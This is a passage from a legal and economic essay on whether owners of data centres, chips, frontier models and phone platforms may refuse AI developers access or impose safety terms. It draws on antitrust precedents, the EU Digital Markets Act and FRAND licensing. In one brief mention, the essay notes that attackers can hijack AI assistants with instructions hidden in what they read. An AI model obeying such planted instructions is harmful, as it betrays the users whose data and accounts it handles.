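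Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, makes a different objection: the doctrine is "too useful to be useful" because it lets a court skip the question of why a company refused access. A company with market power that refuses for an anticompetitive reason already breaks the ordinary law on monopolisation, so the doctrine adds something only when the plaintiff cannot say what was anticompetitive about the refusal. Nachbar sees that as a reason for caution. He would keep access as a remedy that courts can order after finding a violation on other grounds.

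Nachbar also doubts that courts can supervise access. When American regulators made AT&T open its network to other services, working out the details took years of proceedings, even though telephone networks changed slowly. Access orders work best when access has a clear, stable meaning. An order for "equivalent compute" would become hard to apply as soon as the owner installed a new generation of chips.

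Some economists' arguments suggest that AI needs less intervention. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that a little market power may be good for AI because the prospect of monopoly profits encourages innovation. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees the deals between platforms and developers as an efficient division of labour, in which platforms supply money and machines and developers build models. Investment is already high. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon will spend $610 billion on capital projects in 2026, about three times as much as in 2024. But current law rarely requires these companies to share their infrastructure, so the figure cannot show how much they would spend under a stricter law.

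Hovenkamp's distinction is the most helpful of these for AI, because the companies at most risk of losing access to a data centre or a model compete with its owner in another layer. But Nachbar's objection is unusually strong for safety. The main question there is whether a developer withheld a model to prevent harm or to hurt a competitor, and asking whether the model is essential does not answer it.

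### The tests applied to AI

The table applies the American and European tests to three hypothetical disputes. In the first, the owner of a data centre develops its own models and ends the lease of a rival developer. In the second, a leading accelerator maker refuses to supply a customer. In the third, a developer withholds its best model from a company that wants to build on it. The verdicts are estimates, since no court has decided any of them.

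| Requirement | Data-centre lease ended | Accelerators refused | Frontier model withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly or dominance | Unlikely, since there are several large clouds | Likely for Nvidia | Doubtful, since several developers compete |
| No reasonable duplicate (MCI) | Arguable during a shortage | Strong for small customers, weak for the largest | Weak if rivals catch up within months |
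| Denial to a competitor (MCI) | Met | Met only if the customer competes with the maker | Met if the developer sells a similar application |
| Feasible to provide (MCI) | Only with spare capacity | Only with spare supply | Technically easy, but perhaps dangerous |
| Indispensable (Bronner) | Rarely | Probably not, given other makers' chips | Rarely |
| Refusal eliminates competition (Bronner) | Unlikely | Possible for a firm tied to the maker's software | Unlikely |
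| Looser Android Auto test | Plausible for a public cloud | Plausible, especially for software | Plausible once outsiders have access |

The evicted tenant's main difficulty is in the first row of the table. Under the replacement test, a landlord can have exclusive control over one tenant without coming close to a monopoly of the whole market. A court might define the market narrowly, for example as very large clusters of chips available within three months, and the landlord's share could then be much larger. Section 19a of Germany's competition act offers another route, because it lets the authorities restrain certain very large companies without proving dominance in a particular market.

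Feasibility is harder to show for compute than it was for bridges. Trains can take turns on a bridge, but a cluster busy training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. The court in the stadium case said the duty to share ends where sharing would stop the owner from serving its own customers adequately. An owner that refuses access therefore has a good defense if it needs the machines for its own models, but not if it leaves them idle.

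Aspen could help the tenant because the landlord is ending a profitable arrangement that it entered freely. Giving up billions in rent to weaken a rival would resemble the sacrifice that the larger ski resort made. But a landlord with another tenant waiting sacrifices nothing, so the tenant's legal argument is weakest when the landlord has the most leverage. An exit clause, like the one in the SpaceX lease, weakens the argument further.

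In Europe, much depends on why the owner built the data centre. If the owner built it for its own research, as xAI did in Memphis, Bronner probably applies, even if the owner later took tenants. A public cloud is built for outside customers, so a tenant could invoke Android Auto, though it is uncertain whether that ruling extends to data centres. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Old economy, old rules*, reads Lukoil as confirming Bronner for traditional physical infrastructure. Fahraeus and Preti think the Court's wording covers more than digital platforms but would prefer to limit it to them. Peeperkorn would not apply Bronner when an owner stops supplying an existing customer, while other lawyers see no difference between cutting off a customer and refusing a new one.

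Even a tenant with a good case may not regain access to its machines in time. Enel waited more than seven years from its first request to the final ruling. A developer with 90 days' notice would need an emergency order, and Parler's failure to get one shows how quickly a court can rule against a customer that has no strong contract claim.

The accelerator maker is the most likely monopolist, but the customer it refuses may not be its competitor. MCI concerns denials to competitors, so a university that could not buy Nvidia's chips would have no case under it. A cloud provider that competes with one Nvidia has invested in would have a stronger case. Nvidia could still argue that it has more orders than chips and must refuse some customers. A court could ask why it refused this one, and an export ban would fully justify the refusal.

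Under Bronner's strict test of indispensability, the customer would probably lose, because AMD, Google and Amazon offer alternatives and these need not be as good. A European court applied a looser test in Microsoft (2007), where rivals needed information to make their products work with Windows. Fahraeus and Preti report that it considered whether the alternatives would let the rivals compete on an equal footing. A small developer whose code depends on CUDA could argue that the alternatives to Nvidia would not let it do so. Its case would be stronger if Nvidia refused access to the software and not the chips, because Nvidia wrote CUDA for outside programmers, which brings it close to Android Auto. But Hovenkamp's distinction weakens the claim of a rival chip designer that wants CUDA to run on its own hardware, because turning it down would be a primary refusal.

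Withholding a frontier model raises the question of whether competitors could build their own. Only a few companies can afford to, and Brookings points out that even Apple chose Google as a partner for its AI. But that choice doesn't show that Apple was unable to build one, and a company of the developer's size could usually train a comparable model. If competitors catch up in seven months, as Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview suggests, a court may well decide that the company seeking access can wait. The case for requiring access would be stronger if the lead lasted for years.

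A developer that has never offered a model to outsiders is in a safer legal position than one that has. It built the model for its own use, so Bronner protects it. Once it opens an API, an excluded application maker can argue that the developer created a platform for third parties and is closing it to one of them.

### Whether models are essential inputs

Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, argues that European courts should rarely compel access to such models. He expects the market to concentrate, because few companies can afford to build frontier models and each new user makes a successful one more attractive. But he thinks the large technology companies are still competing to create this market, and that they need profits from their successes to pay for failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus. An easy right of access would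 also weaken their incentive to improve the models.

He accepts that courts have moved away from indispensability, so he would focus on justification instead. He would treat a refusal as abusive only if objective evidence left no explanation except the exclusion of competitors. His example of such evidence is the sacrifice of short-term profit in Aspen.

Inge Graef, whom Zapata Sevilla answers, argues for a looser standard where switching costs and network effects protect a leading company. Nobody is likely to displace such a company, so on this view the law should favour competition among the businesses that depend on it. Others add that the big companies have already recovered their research costs from older monopolies, and that new products built on their models could be worth more than any investment lost by requiring access. Philipp Hacker and his co-authors would go further and extend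 the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms, to cover access to models.

Graef's argument is strong where a lead lasts, but frontier models' leads have so far been short. Zapata Sevilla's standard suits that situation better, and it would leave developers free to withhold a model they think dangerous. But under his standard, a plausible safety justification might defeat a claim even if the real motive was commercial. He also wrote before the Android Auto judgment, which requires the owner of an open platform to put forward a justification.

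### Access on harsh terms

A data-centre owner might let its rival stay only if the rival's model follows the owner's rules on what to refuse. In Europe, the rival may then have a stronger legal case than if the owner had evicted it, because under Slovak Telekom it need not show that access is indispensable, only that the terms harm competition. TeliaSonera applies a similar rule to a margin squeeze, in which a supplier sets its wholesale and retail prices so close together that an equally efficient rival cannot make a profit.

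American law gives the tenant less protection. Under MCI, an offer on harsh terms may not count as a denial of access. In linkLine (2009), the Supreme Court rejected a margin-squeeze claim because a company with no duty to deal has no duty to offer attractive terms.

Even under European law, a court would judge a safety term by its effect on competition, not its merits. It might reject a rule that made the tenant's model less useful than the owner's, but it would probably uphold one that the owner also applied to its own models, however much the tenant disagreed with it. Courts can use the Android Auto judgment to set a fee for access, but not to choose between two safety policies. A judge who ordered the owner to keep serving the tenant on fair terms would still have to decide whose rules the model should follow.

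## Safety as a reason to refuse or restrict access

Judges who are reluctant to choose between two safety policies can still ask whether the owner of a bottleneck was fit to make that choice. The owner knows its facility better than outsiders do and often bears part of the loss from an accident, but it may also profit from finding a competitor unsafe. Courts and regulators have dealt with this conflict of interest for about seventy years, in disputes over telephones, boilers, nail guns and lately AI assistants, and they have seldom left the decision to the owner alone.

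### Nails, burners and boilers

Hilti, a toolmaker from Liechtenstein, sells nail guns that use explosive cartridges to drive nails into steel or concrete. In the 1980s it held patents on the cartridge strips for its guns, while two British firms, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails that fitted the guns. Builders who wanted those nails still needed the strips, but Hilti tied the sale of its strips to the sale of its own nails. According to the 1991 judgment of the EU's General Court, Hilti said it did this to avoid accidents with defective nails.

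The court rejected this defence without deciding whether the rival nails were dangerous. Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, but Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. Hilti said that a complaint would have hurt its rivals more than its own measures did. The court replied that a ban by the authorities would have been lawful, and that their refusal to impose one would have made Hilti's accusations hard to keep up. In the court's view, a dominant company should not drive products off the market because it thinks them dangerous, even if it is right. If parts from different makers did not work safely together, the solution was legislation.

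Hilti did secure one safety term without criticism. Its competitors could claim licences to make the patented strips, and the licence obliged them to take reasonable precautions to make the strips safe for Hilti's guns. The European Commission (1987) noted, in the decision Hilti was challenging, that the parties agreed on this wording after Britain's Comptroller of Patents had found that the public interest justified it. Hilti could therefore insist on safe strips once an official with no commercial interest in nails had agreed with it. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Jacobs* (Jacobs, 1993) records that Hilti was fined 6 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro, for its unilateral measures. Hilti lost its last appeal in 1994.

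American courts have been equally wary of industries that judge safety for all their members. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had picked an engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw. According to LexPlug's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society's defence was that bidding would produce deceptively low offers, and the winners would do inferior work that endangered the public.

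In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to examine whether bidding made buildings less safe. Congress had decided in favour of competition, and an exception for dangerous goods and services would have left the Sherman Act with little force. Clients could weigh safety against price, and the states already licensed engineers. Quinn (1980) points out in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that the ruling does not require anyone to bid. An engineer who thinks that bidding leads to bad bridges can still refuse, but the profession can't make every engineer refuse. AI developers that agreed to withhold a risky product might face the same objection, although each of them could lawfully withhold it alone.

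Private safety codes become bottlenecks when utilities or governments rely on them. Radiant Burners twice failed to obtain the American Gas Association's seal for its ceramic gas burner, which was used to heat buildings. The association's members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners. The company claimed that its burner was as safe as those with the seal, that the association's tests were not objective, and that the utilities refused to supply gas to any burner without the seal. An independent laboratory or a city inspector could have tested the burner. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead. The Court had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so it did not decide whether the burner was safe, but it held that a group boycott could be illegal even if the group gave safety as its reason and the victim was a single small company.

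Hydrolevel (1982) shows that a few people can distort how a safety code is interpreted. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. Hydrolevel sold a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. The market leader had an executive on the committee that interpreted the code. He helped draft a question to the committee about devices with a delay, and the committee's chairman helped draft the answer, which implied that such devices were unsafe. The market leader's salesmen then showed the answer to customers. The society as a whole had not approved any of this, but the Supreme Court held it liable because it had let its volunteers speak in its name and was best placed to stop them. A panel with no competitors on it could have answered the question.

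In Allied Tube (1988), steel makers openly fought a proposal to allow electrical wiring in plastic pipes, which competed with steel ones. The National Fire Protection Association was about to adopt it. The steel makers argued that plastic pipes would give off toxic fumes in a fire. They also recruited 230 new members to the association, paid for them to attend the annual meeting and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that the steel makers had not used the least restrictive way to express their opposition, and the Supreme Court denied them the immunity that protects people who lobby a legislature. The worry about fumes may have been sincere. The justices accepted that private codes can do a lot of good when experts decide on the merits and the procedure keeps commercial interests out.

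The industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed for testing AI models would face these risks. The developers funding it would have the most expertise and the most to gain from a test that a competitor fails. Hydrolevel suggests that courts would hold such a body liable for what its members did in its name, which should encourage it to choose its panels carefully.

### Security in the app store

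Apple has had more success than any of these defendants. It requires developers to distribute iPhone apps through its own store, where its staff review them, and to use its payment system for digital purchases, on which it charged a commission of up to 30%. In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, slipped its own payment option into the game. Apple removed the game from its store, and Epic sued.

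Apple argued that human reviewers catch malicious software, fraud and invasions of privacy that automatic scans miss. But competing stores could have reviewed apps themselves, and Epic pointed to the Mac, where Apple scans programs for malware but lets people install them from anywhere. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that Apple's restrictions harmed competition. It also accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for them, because many people buy iPhones for those qualities and those who prefer an open system can buy an Android phone. Epic then had to show that a less restrictive arrangement would work about as well at about the same cost, and the court held that it had not.

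Later rulings have left that holding in place but limited what a store owner can do with it. In 2025 the trial judge found Apple in contempt of a separate order to let developers tell customers about cheaper ways to pay. Apple had, among other things, shown users alarming full-screen warnings when they followed a link out of an app. Epic also won a jury verdict against Google, and the 2024 order in that case required Google to open Android to competing stores but let it screen them for security. If anyone challenged the screening, Google had to prove that it was strictly necessary and narrowly tailored, whereas Apple had won partly because Epic carried the burden of proposing something better. Epic and Google have since asked the judge to change the order.

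The Ninth Circuit's reasoning applies only partly to AI. A business that wants a cautious chatbot can choose a cloud with strict rules, just as a cautious person can choose an iPhone. But a contract term meant to stop a model from helping with a pathogen protects people who chose neither the model nor the cloud, so customer demand doesn't show how much protection they need.

### How AT&T lost the power to decide alone

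For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran nearly all of America's telephone network and owned the telephones in people's homes. Its terms of service barred customers from attaching anything it had not supplied. AT&T argued that the network was one connected machine and that a bad device in one house could damage equipment, injure repairmen or spoil other people's calls.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that snapped onto a telephone mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. AT&T told customers to stop using it, and the maker complained to the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 1955 the FCC sided with AT&T because the cup made speech somewhat less clear. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956. The judges observed that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that customers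 had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

AT&T then relaxed its terms for harmless accessories but still barred devices that connected its network to anything else. Thomas Carter sold about 3,500 of one such device, the Carterfone. It was a cradle that held a telephone handset and relayed calls to a two-way radio, so that ranchers and oil workers could talk far from any phone line. When Carter sued, the court sent the question to the FCC. In 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone did not harm the network and that the ban was unlawful because it covered harmless devices along with harmful ones. It invited AT&T to propose terms aimed at preventing actual harm.

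AT&T's proposed terms let customers connect their own equipment only through a protective device that AT&T supplied for a monthly charge. AT&T's own telephones did not need one. In 1970 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences confirmed that careless connections could harm the network, for example through dangerous voltages or signals that were too strong. It also found that a properly enforced certification programme could protect the network as well as AT&T's device did. AT&T was right about the danger, but that did not settle who should guard against it. A jury later found the protective device anticompetitive, and in 1983 an appeals court upheld damages of more than $270 million for one equipment maker, Litton.

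From 1975 the FCC replaced AT&T's judgment with its own registration programme, under Part 68 of its rules, which came into operation in 1977. Manufacturers who showed that their equipment stayed within published technical limits could register it and sell it to anyone with a telephone socket. The limits also applied to AT&T's equipment. Much later the FCC let an industry council take over the technical details, but AT&T never regained the power to set them alone.

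Part 68 also defined harm narrowly, as electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the network, faulty billing, or worse service for other people. A telephone that merely sounded bad to its owner broke no rule. Manufacturers could therefore disagree about almost everything else, and they seem to have done so, given the answering machines, fax machines and modems that followed.

A cloud provider could use a similar definition. It has a strong claim to stop a customer from attacking its machines, endangering its staff or disrupting its other customers, because it knows those dangers better than anyone. It is no better placed than others to judge what a customer's model should tell a teenager about drugs. The comparison does not hold for the gravest risks, since a model that helps someone make a weapon hurts people outside the data centre, and the provider has reason to care about that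 harm but no special knowledge of it.

### Integrity under the Digital Markets Act

The closest current rule is Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act. It requires gatekeepers, very large platforms that the European Commission has designated, to give other companies free access to the phone operating system features that their own products use. A gatekeeper may still take measures to protect the integrity of its system, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and the gatekeeper justifies them.

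The Commission first read this exception very strictly. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal analysis, describes the Commission's March 2025 decision on connecting headphones, watches and other devices to iPhones. The Commission held that only integrity counted as a justification, because lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection. Apple could not refuse a company access merely because Apple did not trust it, since nobody outside Apple can check that judgment. Nor could Apple decide which companies deserved access.

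That position has softened because of AI assistants. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 features of Android, the operating system on about 60% of European users' phones, to assistants that compete with its own Gemini. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains the features, which include starting an assistant by voice, reading what is on the screen, running a model on the phone's own chips, and taking actions in other apps, such as ordering a meal. Google must open most of them by August 2027, and it must offer competitors any function it adds to these features for its own services.

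Google may require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before it can use five of the features: those that let it search the data apps store on the phone, anticipate what the user wants, act inside other apps, operate the screen by itself and change system settings. Google may not add commercial conditions. It must publish draft standards by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. The assessors, who will include independent certifiers as well as Google, have four weeks to decide on each application.

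Wolters Kluwer objects that Google has again become the judge of its competitors. The five features are the ones a rival assistant needs most. One criterion is that an assistant be adequately hardened against the main risks of AI agents, and an outsider cannot easily measure this. Google also approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate and chooses the body that hears appeals. It can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users, but the decision does not specify how strong that evidence has to be. On this analysis, the Commission most likely made the change because it considers AI agents riskier than headphones.

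This arrangement resembles the middle stage of the AT&T case, when the company had to admit outsiders but still administered the safeguards. The Commission has gone further than the FCC had at that point by setting deadlines, requiring consultation on the standards and ruling out commercial conditions. Much will depend on whether the certifiers are independent in practice.

Google has appealed against this decision and a parallel one on search data, saying that they would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. The appeal went to the General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. The same court decided Hilti. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), a blog post, doubts that "non-technical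 government bureaucrats" should design complex systems. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the draft measures well targeted because they cover the access points that determine whether an assistant can work properly on an Android phone, but the draft did not yet contain the certification scheme.

Apple has chosen for now not to open its features to other assistants. In June 2026 it announced a new assistant, Siri AI, and said that European iPhone and iPad users would not get it. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would force it to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps, and that security researchers have already shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple had proposed launching Siri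 AI immediately and phasing in an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, over 18 months so that other assistants could use the same features safely.

The Commission treated this as a request for an exemption from the law. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that a spokesman compared the Commission to a police officer who "would not exempt a driver from respecting the speed limit". According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, 18 months without competitors might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market, and Apple had offered no concrete proposal that complied with the law. Apple says it offered several proposals. Both accounts may be accurate if all of those proposals included the delay.

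The risk Apple describes is real, but the timetable is the weak point in its argument. If an assistant with control over other apps is too dangerous to release until the intermediary is ready, Siri AI might be too, because attackers can also hide instructions in the material it reads. Apple could reply that it has tested Siri AI and cannot vouch for other assistants. But companies such as Gray Swan already measure how well models resist such attacks, so Apple could have proposed a pass mark for all assistants, including Siri AI.

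### A test for safety terms

These disputes suggest four questions to ask about an AI controller's safety term. No court has adopted them as a set, though Article 6(7) comes close to combining the first and third.

1. Does the term address a real and specific risk? AT&T's ban failed here because it covered harmless devices.
2. Is the controller at least as well placed to judge the risk as any public body? Hilti lost on this point.
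3. Is the term the least restrictive way to reduce the risk? The FCC's technical limits protected the network as well as AT&T's compulsory device did, and left manufacturers freer.
4. Does the controller hold its own products to the same rule? AT&T did not.

Elon Musk announced that SpaceX may reclaim its machines at the Memphis data centre if a customer's AI harms humanity. This condition works badly as a safety measure. It does not specify a risk, so a developer cannot know what to avoid and a judge could not tell whether the condition had been met. SpaceX has no obvious advantage in judging whether Claude is dangerous, since Anthropic runs the tests and governments can order their own. Taking back the entire data centre would stop every use of the model, including harmless ones. A milder term could require the developer to fix a specific fault by a given date, or to suspend one model.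 Musk has not said that SpaceX's own model, Grok, would lose its machines if it harmed humanity.

A safety ban can be specific about the risk, limited in its remedy and applied equally to the provider and its customers. Suppose a cloud provider bars customers from offering any model that gives step-by-step help in making a pathogen on a published list. An outside laboratory tests each model before release and again after major changes. If a model fails, the customer must block such answers within three days or withdraw that model, but its other services continue. The provider's own models are subject to the same test.

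On the second question, the precise ban passes only while no public body is doing the same job. If a government introduces a compulsory test for pathogens, the provider should accept the result or explain what its own test adds. Otherwise, like Hilti, it would be using its control of supply to overrule an official judgment. Some private terms can be useful until a public rule replaces them, and it would help if the contract made them lapse at that point.

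A term can be precise and still be wrong. A requirement to answer every lawful request is precise, and a controller could defend it by citing the harm that refusals do. But the controller would find it hard to answer the first question, because the claimed harm is spread over millions of ordinary conversations. A ban on publishing model weights is also precise, and it addresses the real risk that people will remove the safeguards. But a developer who thinks open weights are safer might argue under the third question that publishing only models that cannot help with weapons would reduce the risk just as much.

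The third question helps pluralism most because it favours terms that specify a result over terms that specify a method. If a cloud provider requires that a model not help with listed pathogens, one developer can filter the training data, another can train the model to refuse, and another can monitor conversations. If the provider instead requires one particular filter, all three share its blind spots. A provider that specifies results still decides which harms matter, so developers keep their different methods but lose some freedom to act on different values. A developer that thinks the listed pathogens are harmless would still have to comply.

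Who bears the burden of proof matters almost as much as what must be proved. Epic lost because it could not prove that a less restrictive arrangement would work, though Apple had far more information about its own security. Article 6(7) requires the gatekeeper to justify its restrictions, and the Android Auto judgment likewise required Google to present its own security case. The European approach seems fairer because a developer facing a safety term usually cannot see the controller's evidence. However, under this approach a controller with a valid but hard-to-prove concern may lose.

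### When public bodies are too slow

The obvious objection is that AI may not leave time for regulators to act. The FCC's registration programme began nine years after the Carterfone decision, and in that time the worst that could happen was a damaged exchange or an injured repairman. AI capabilities can change within months, and some mistakes would be permanent, because nobody can recall published model weights or undo an epidemic. If a cloud provider sees a customer's model helping someone make a weapon, telling the provider to write to the authorities and wait, as Hilti should have done, could be disastrous.

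EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing on the EU's draft measures, argues that they suit today's conversational assistants but include no way to revise access rights as assistants become agents that act without continuous supervision. It proposes open access at the app level, with deeper access only for products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act. The July decision adopted something similar for the five sensitive features, except that Google writes the standards. Apple also says that the risks are "quickly increasing in frequency and scope".

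A rough calculation shows how far the objection reaches. Suppose a controller suspects that a customer's model is about to cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that cutting the customer off by mistake would cost $6 billion, as in the earlier example of a developer that loses its machines for six months. Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is right. Cutting off is worthwhile if

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 6

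in billions of dollars, which holds whenever *p* is above about 0.6%. At a claimed loss of $10 trillion, 0.06% is enough. So the greater the imagined disaster, the less evidence the controller needs, and a controller that names a sufficiently terrible outcome can justify almost anything. A vague clause about humanity invites exactly this reasoning, and the person estimating *p* may be a competitor.

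The calculation changes if a public body can take over and decide within a week. The controller then needs only a week's suspension, which costs the customer about $250 million at $1 billion a month. But the controller can count only the harm that would have happened during that week, because the public body can prevent the rest. If that is a fiftieth of the total, $20 billion is at stake, and the suspension is worthwhile when *p* exceeds about 1.2%. A brief suspension is still easy to justify, and a larger feared disaster still lowers the threshold, but the controller also has to show that the disaster could happen before anyone else could act.

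This argues for a narrow emergency power. The controller could suspend a model immediately for a specific danger, but would have to send its evidence to a public body the same day and restore service after a fixed period unless that body upheld the suspension. Google's power to suspend assistants temporarily is a partial precedent, though it lacks a clear standard of evidence and Google picks the appeal body. A controller could still abuse the power by suspending a competitor for a week before every important release, so it should probably pay for the resulting losses when its evidence turns out to be flimsy.

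Emergency powers do not address slow dangers, such as a gradual loss of oversight, because no single week stands out as an emergency. Public bodies can at least deliberate about these dangers if they have the staff and access. Where no competent authority exists, the second question in the test is already settled and the controller may be the best judge available, but a court should then apply the other three questions more strictly.

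Amazon's conduct in June 2026 shows that going to public authorities can also be fast. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's compute and could have made its own demands, but it reported the flaw in Fable 5 to the government, as Hilti had neglected to do with its safety concerns. The report went to the White House, and the Commerce Department restricted the model within three weeks of its release, although Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. Leaving the decision to a public authority removes the conflict of interest, but the authority can still be hasty or mistaken, and its mistakes affect every cloud at once.

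## FRAND: fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms applied to safety

Phone and computer makers often need inventions their competitors own. The owner keeps its property and gets paid, but it has promised in advance to license the invention on FRAND terms. If the parties cannot agree on what that promise requires, a judge or an arbitrator decides. This arrangement suggests a middle course for safety terms, between leaving them to the controller and handing them to a government.

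### Hold-up and the promise that limits it

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together, as Wi-Fi does. Standards bodies, where engineers from competing companies write these specifications, often choose patented techniques. Anyone who builds a compliant product then needs a licence for each of these patents, which are called standard-essential patents.

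Suppose a patented way of compressing video saves a manufacturer 10 cents per device compared with the next-best technique. Before the standards body chooses, the patent owner cannot charge much more than 10 cents, because the body could pick the other technique. Once the whole industry has adopted the patented one, a manufacturer that avoids it can no longer sell compatible devices. If losing compatibility would cost the manufacturer $5 per device, the owner can charge nearly $5. The increase of nearly $4.90 comes from the adoption of the standard, not from the quality of the invention. This is called hold-up, and Palihapitiya thought SpaceX could use it against Anthropic.

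When the EU's Court of Justice decided *Huawei v ZTE* in 2015, patent owners had declared more than 4,700 patents essential to the 4G mobile standard. If each owner asks for a little too much in royalties, the total can exceed the value of the product.

Standards bodies therefore ask for the FRAND promise while they still have a choice. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) gives the owner three months to promise irrevocably that it will license on FRAND terms. If the owner refuses, ETSI looks for another technology, and if there is none it stops work on the standard. But ETSI does not define FRAND terms or check whether the patents are valid, so courts have had to supply the meaning. (Some bodies say "RAND", and courts treat the two as equivalent.)

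The promise also has to protect the patent owner against hold-out, in which a manufacturer that is sure of eventually getting a licence may use the patent for years while dragging out the talks and paying nothing.

### How courts turned the words into rules

In October 2010 Motorola offered Microsoft licences to two groups of patents, one for Wi-Fi and one for the H.264 video standard. For each group it asked for 2.25% of the price of the finished product, such as an Xbox or a Windows computer. Microsoft sued Motorola for breaking its promise to license them on FRAND terms. Motorola asked courts to ban the products, and Microsoft moved its European distribution centre from Germany to the Netherlands in case a German court granted a ban.

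Judge James Robart held that Microsoft could enforce a promise Motorola had made to the standards bodies. He then had to set a reasonable royalty, since without one a jury could hardly decide whether Motorola had broken its promise. He imagined a negotiation between two willing companies that both knew about the promise. For each of 26 patents, he asked how much it contributed to the standard, what alternatives had existed, and how much it mattered to Microsoft's products.

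Robart set the royalty at about half a cent per device for the video patents and 3.71 cents for the Wi-Fi patents. In its letters, Motorola had asked for $4.50 on a $200 console for each group, which is about 800 times his video rate, 120 times his Wi-Fi rate, and more than 20 times the top of the range he thought acceptable for either. The jury awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, mostly for moving the distribution centre, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the result in 2015. Robart did not require a first offer to be reasonable, as long as the patent owner made it in good faith and a reasonable licence eventually followed.

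The European case was about procedure. Huawei owned a patent essential to the 4G standard, and ZTE sold equipment that used it without paying. After some months of fruitless talks Huawei asked a German court to ban the equipment. The CJEU held that a dominant owner that has made a FRAND promise may do this only if it has first done its part in a sequence of steps:

1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
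2. The user says that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer that states the royalty and how it calculated it.
4. The user responds promptly and in good faith. If it rejects the offer, it makes a specific written counter-offer.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the user provides security for its use of the patent, such as a bank guarantee. The two may also agree to let an independent third party set the royalty.

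A patent owner that skips its steps may be abusing its dominance, and a user that stalls loses its protection. The owner has to make the first offer because only it knows what its other licensees pay. The user can still dispute whether the patent is valid.

In Unwired Planet v Huawei (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered what "non-discriminatory" requires. Unwired Planet had given Samsung a cheaper licence in 2016, and Huawei wanted the same price, which the court refused. SCL's *Supreme Court unanimously dismisses appeals in FRAND telecommunications cases* explains that the patent owner must offer everybody one price list, based on the value of the patents and not on who the customer is, but need not give everybody the best price it has given anybody. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court gave weight to ETSI's removal of such a requirement from its policy in 1993. Bristows,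 another firm, adds that the judges thought charging different prices was common and often rational, and left any harm to competition to competition law.

American competition law has done little to enforce FRAND promises. Qualcomm, which makes modem chips for phones, sold them only to phone makers that also took a licence to its patents, and it refused to license competing chip makers. A trial judge found this illegal and ordered changes worldwide. The Ninth Circuit reversed her in *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Inc* (2020), distinguishing anticompetitive behaviour from "hypercompetitive" behaviour, which antitrust law allows. The court found no antitrust duty to deal with competitors, and it left any breach of a FRAND promise to contract and patent law. Cotter (2020) recounts in *Two Errors in the Ninth Circuit's Qualcomm Opinion* that the Justice Department argued for Qualcomm against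 the FTC, whose own commissioners had split evenly.

In America, a company's claim to FRAND terms depends on a promise, and Microsoft won because Motorola had promised to license its patents on those terms. A company that has received no promise has to rely on antitrust doctrines under which most plaintiffs have lost since Trinko.

### Licences that run while the dispute continues

A right to fair terms does little for a manufacturer whose products are banned while a court decides those terms. English courts began to deal with this in 2024, in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Panasonic v Xiaomi*. Both companies had promised to accept whatever global licence an English court set, but Panasonic was also asking courts in Germany and elsewhere to ban Xiaomi's phones. The Court of Appeal declared that a willing licensor in Panasonic's position would grant an interim licence until the final terms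 were known. According to EPLAW, the court reasoned that Panasonic's other lawsuits could only be meant to extract more than the English court would award, which was a breach of good faith.

Linklaters' *SEPs and FRAND licensing* (2024) reports that one of the three judges, Lord Justice Phillips, worried that the interim licence would have only a brief effect and was mainly aimed at influencing foreign courts. The companies settled soon afterwards.

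Bird & Bird's *Court of Appeal grants interim licence in battle between Ericsson and Lenovo* recounts a harder case that followed within months, in which the appeal court overruled a trial judge who had refused Lenovo an interim licence from Ericsson. Kappos (2025), a former head of the US patent office, objects in *Direction of UK courts on interim SEP licences spells doom* that this threatens standards built on new inventions. He worries about the reverse of hold-up: if a manufacturer can always get a licence from a friendly court, inventors may stop offering their best work to standards bodies.

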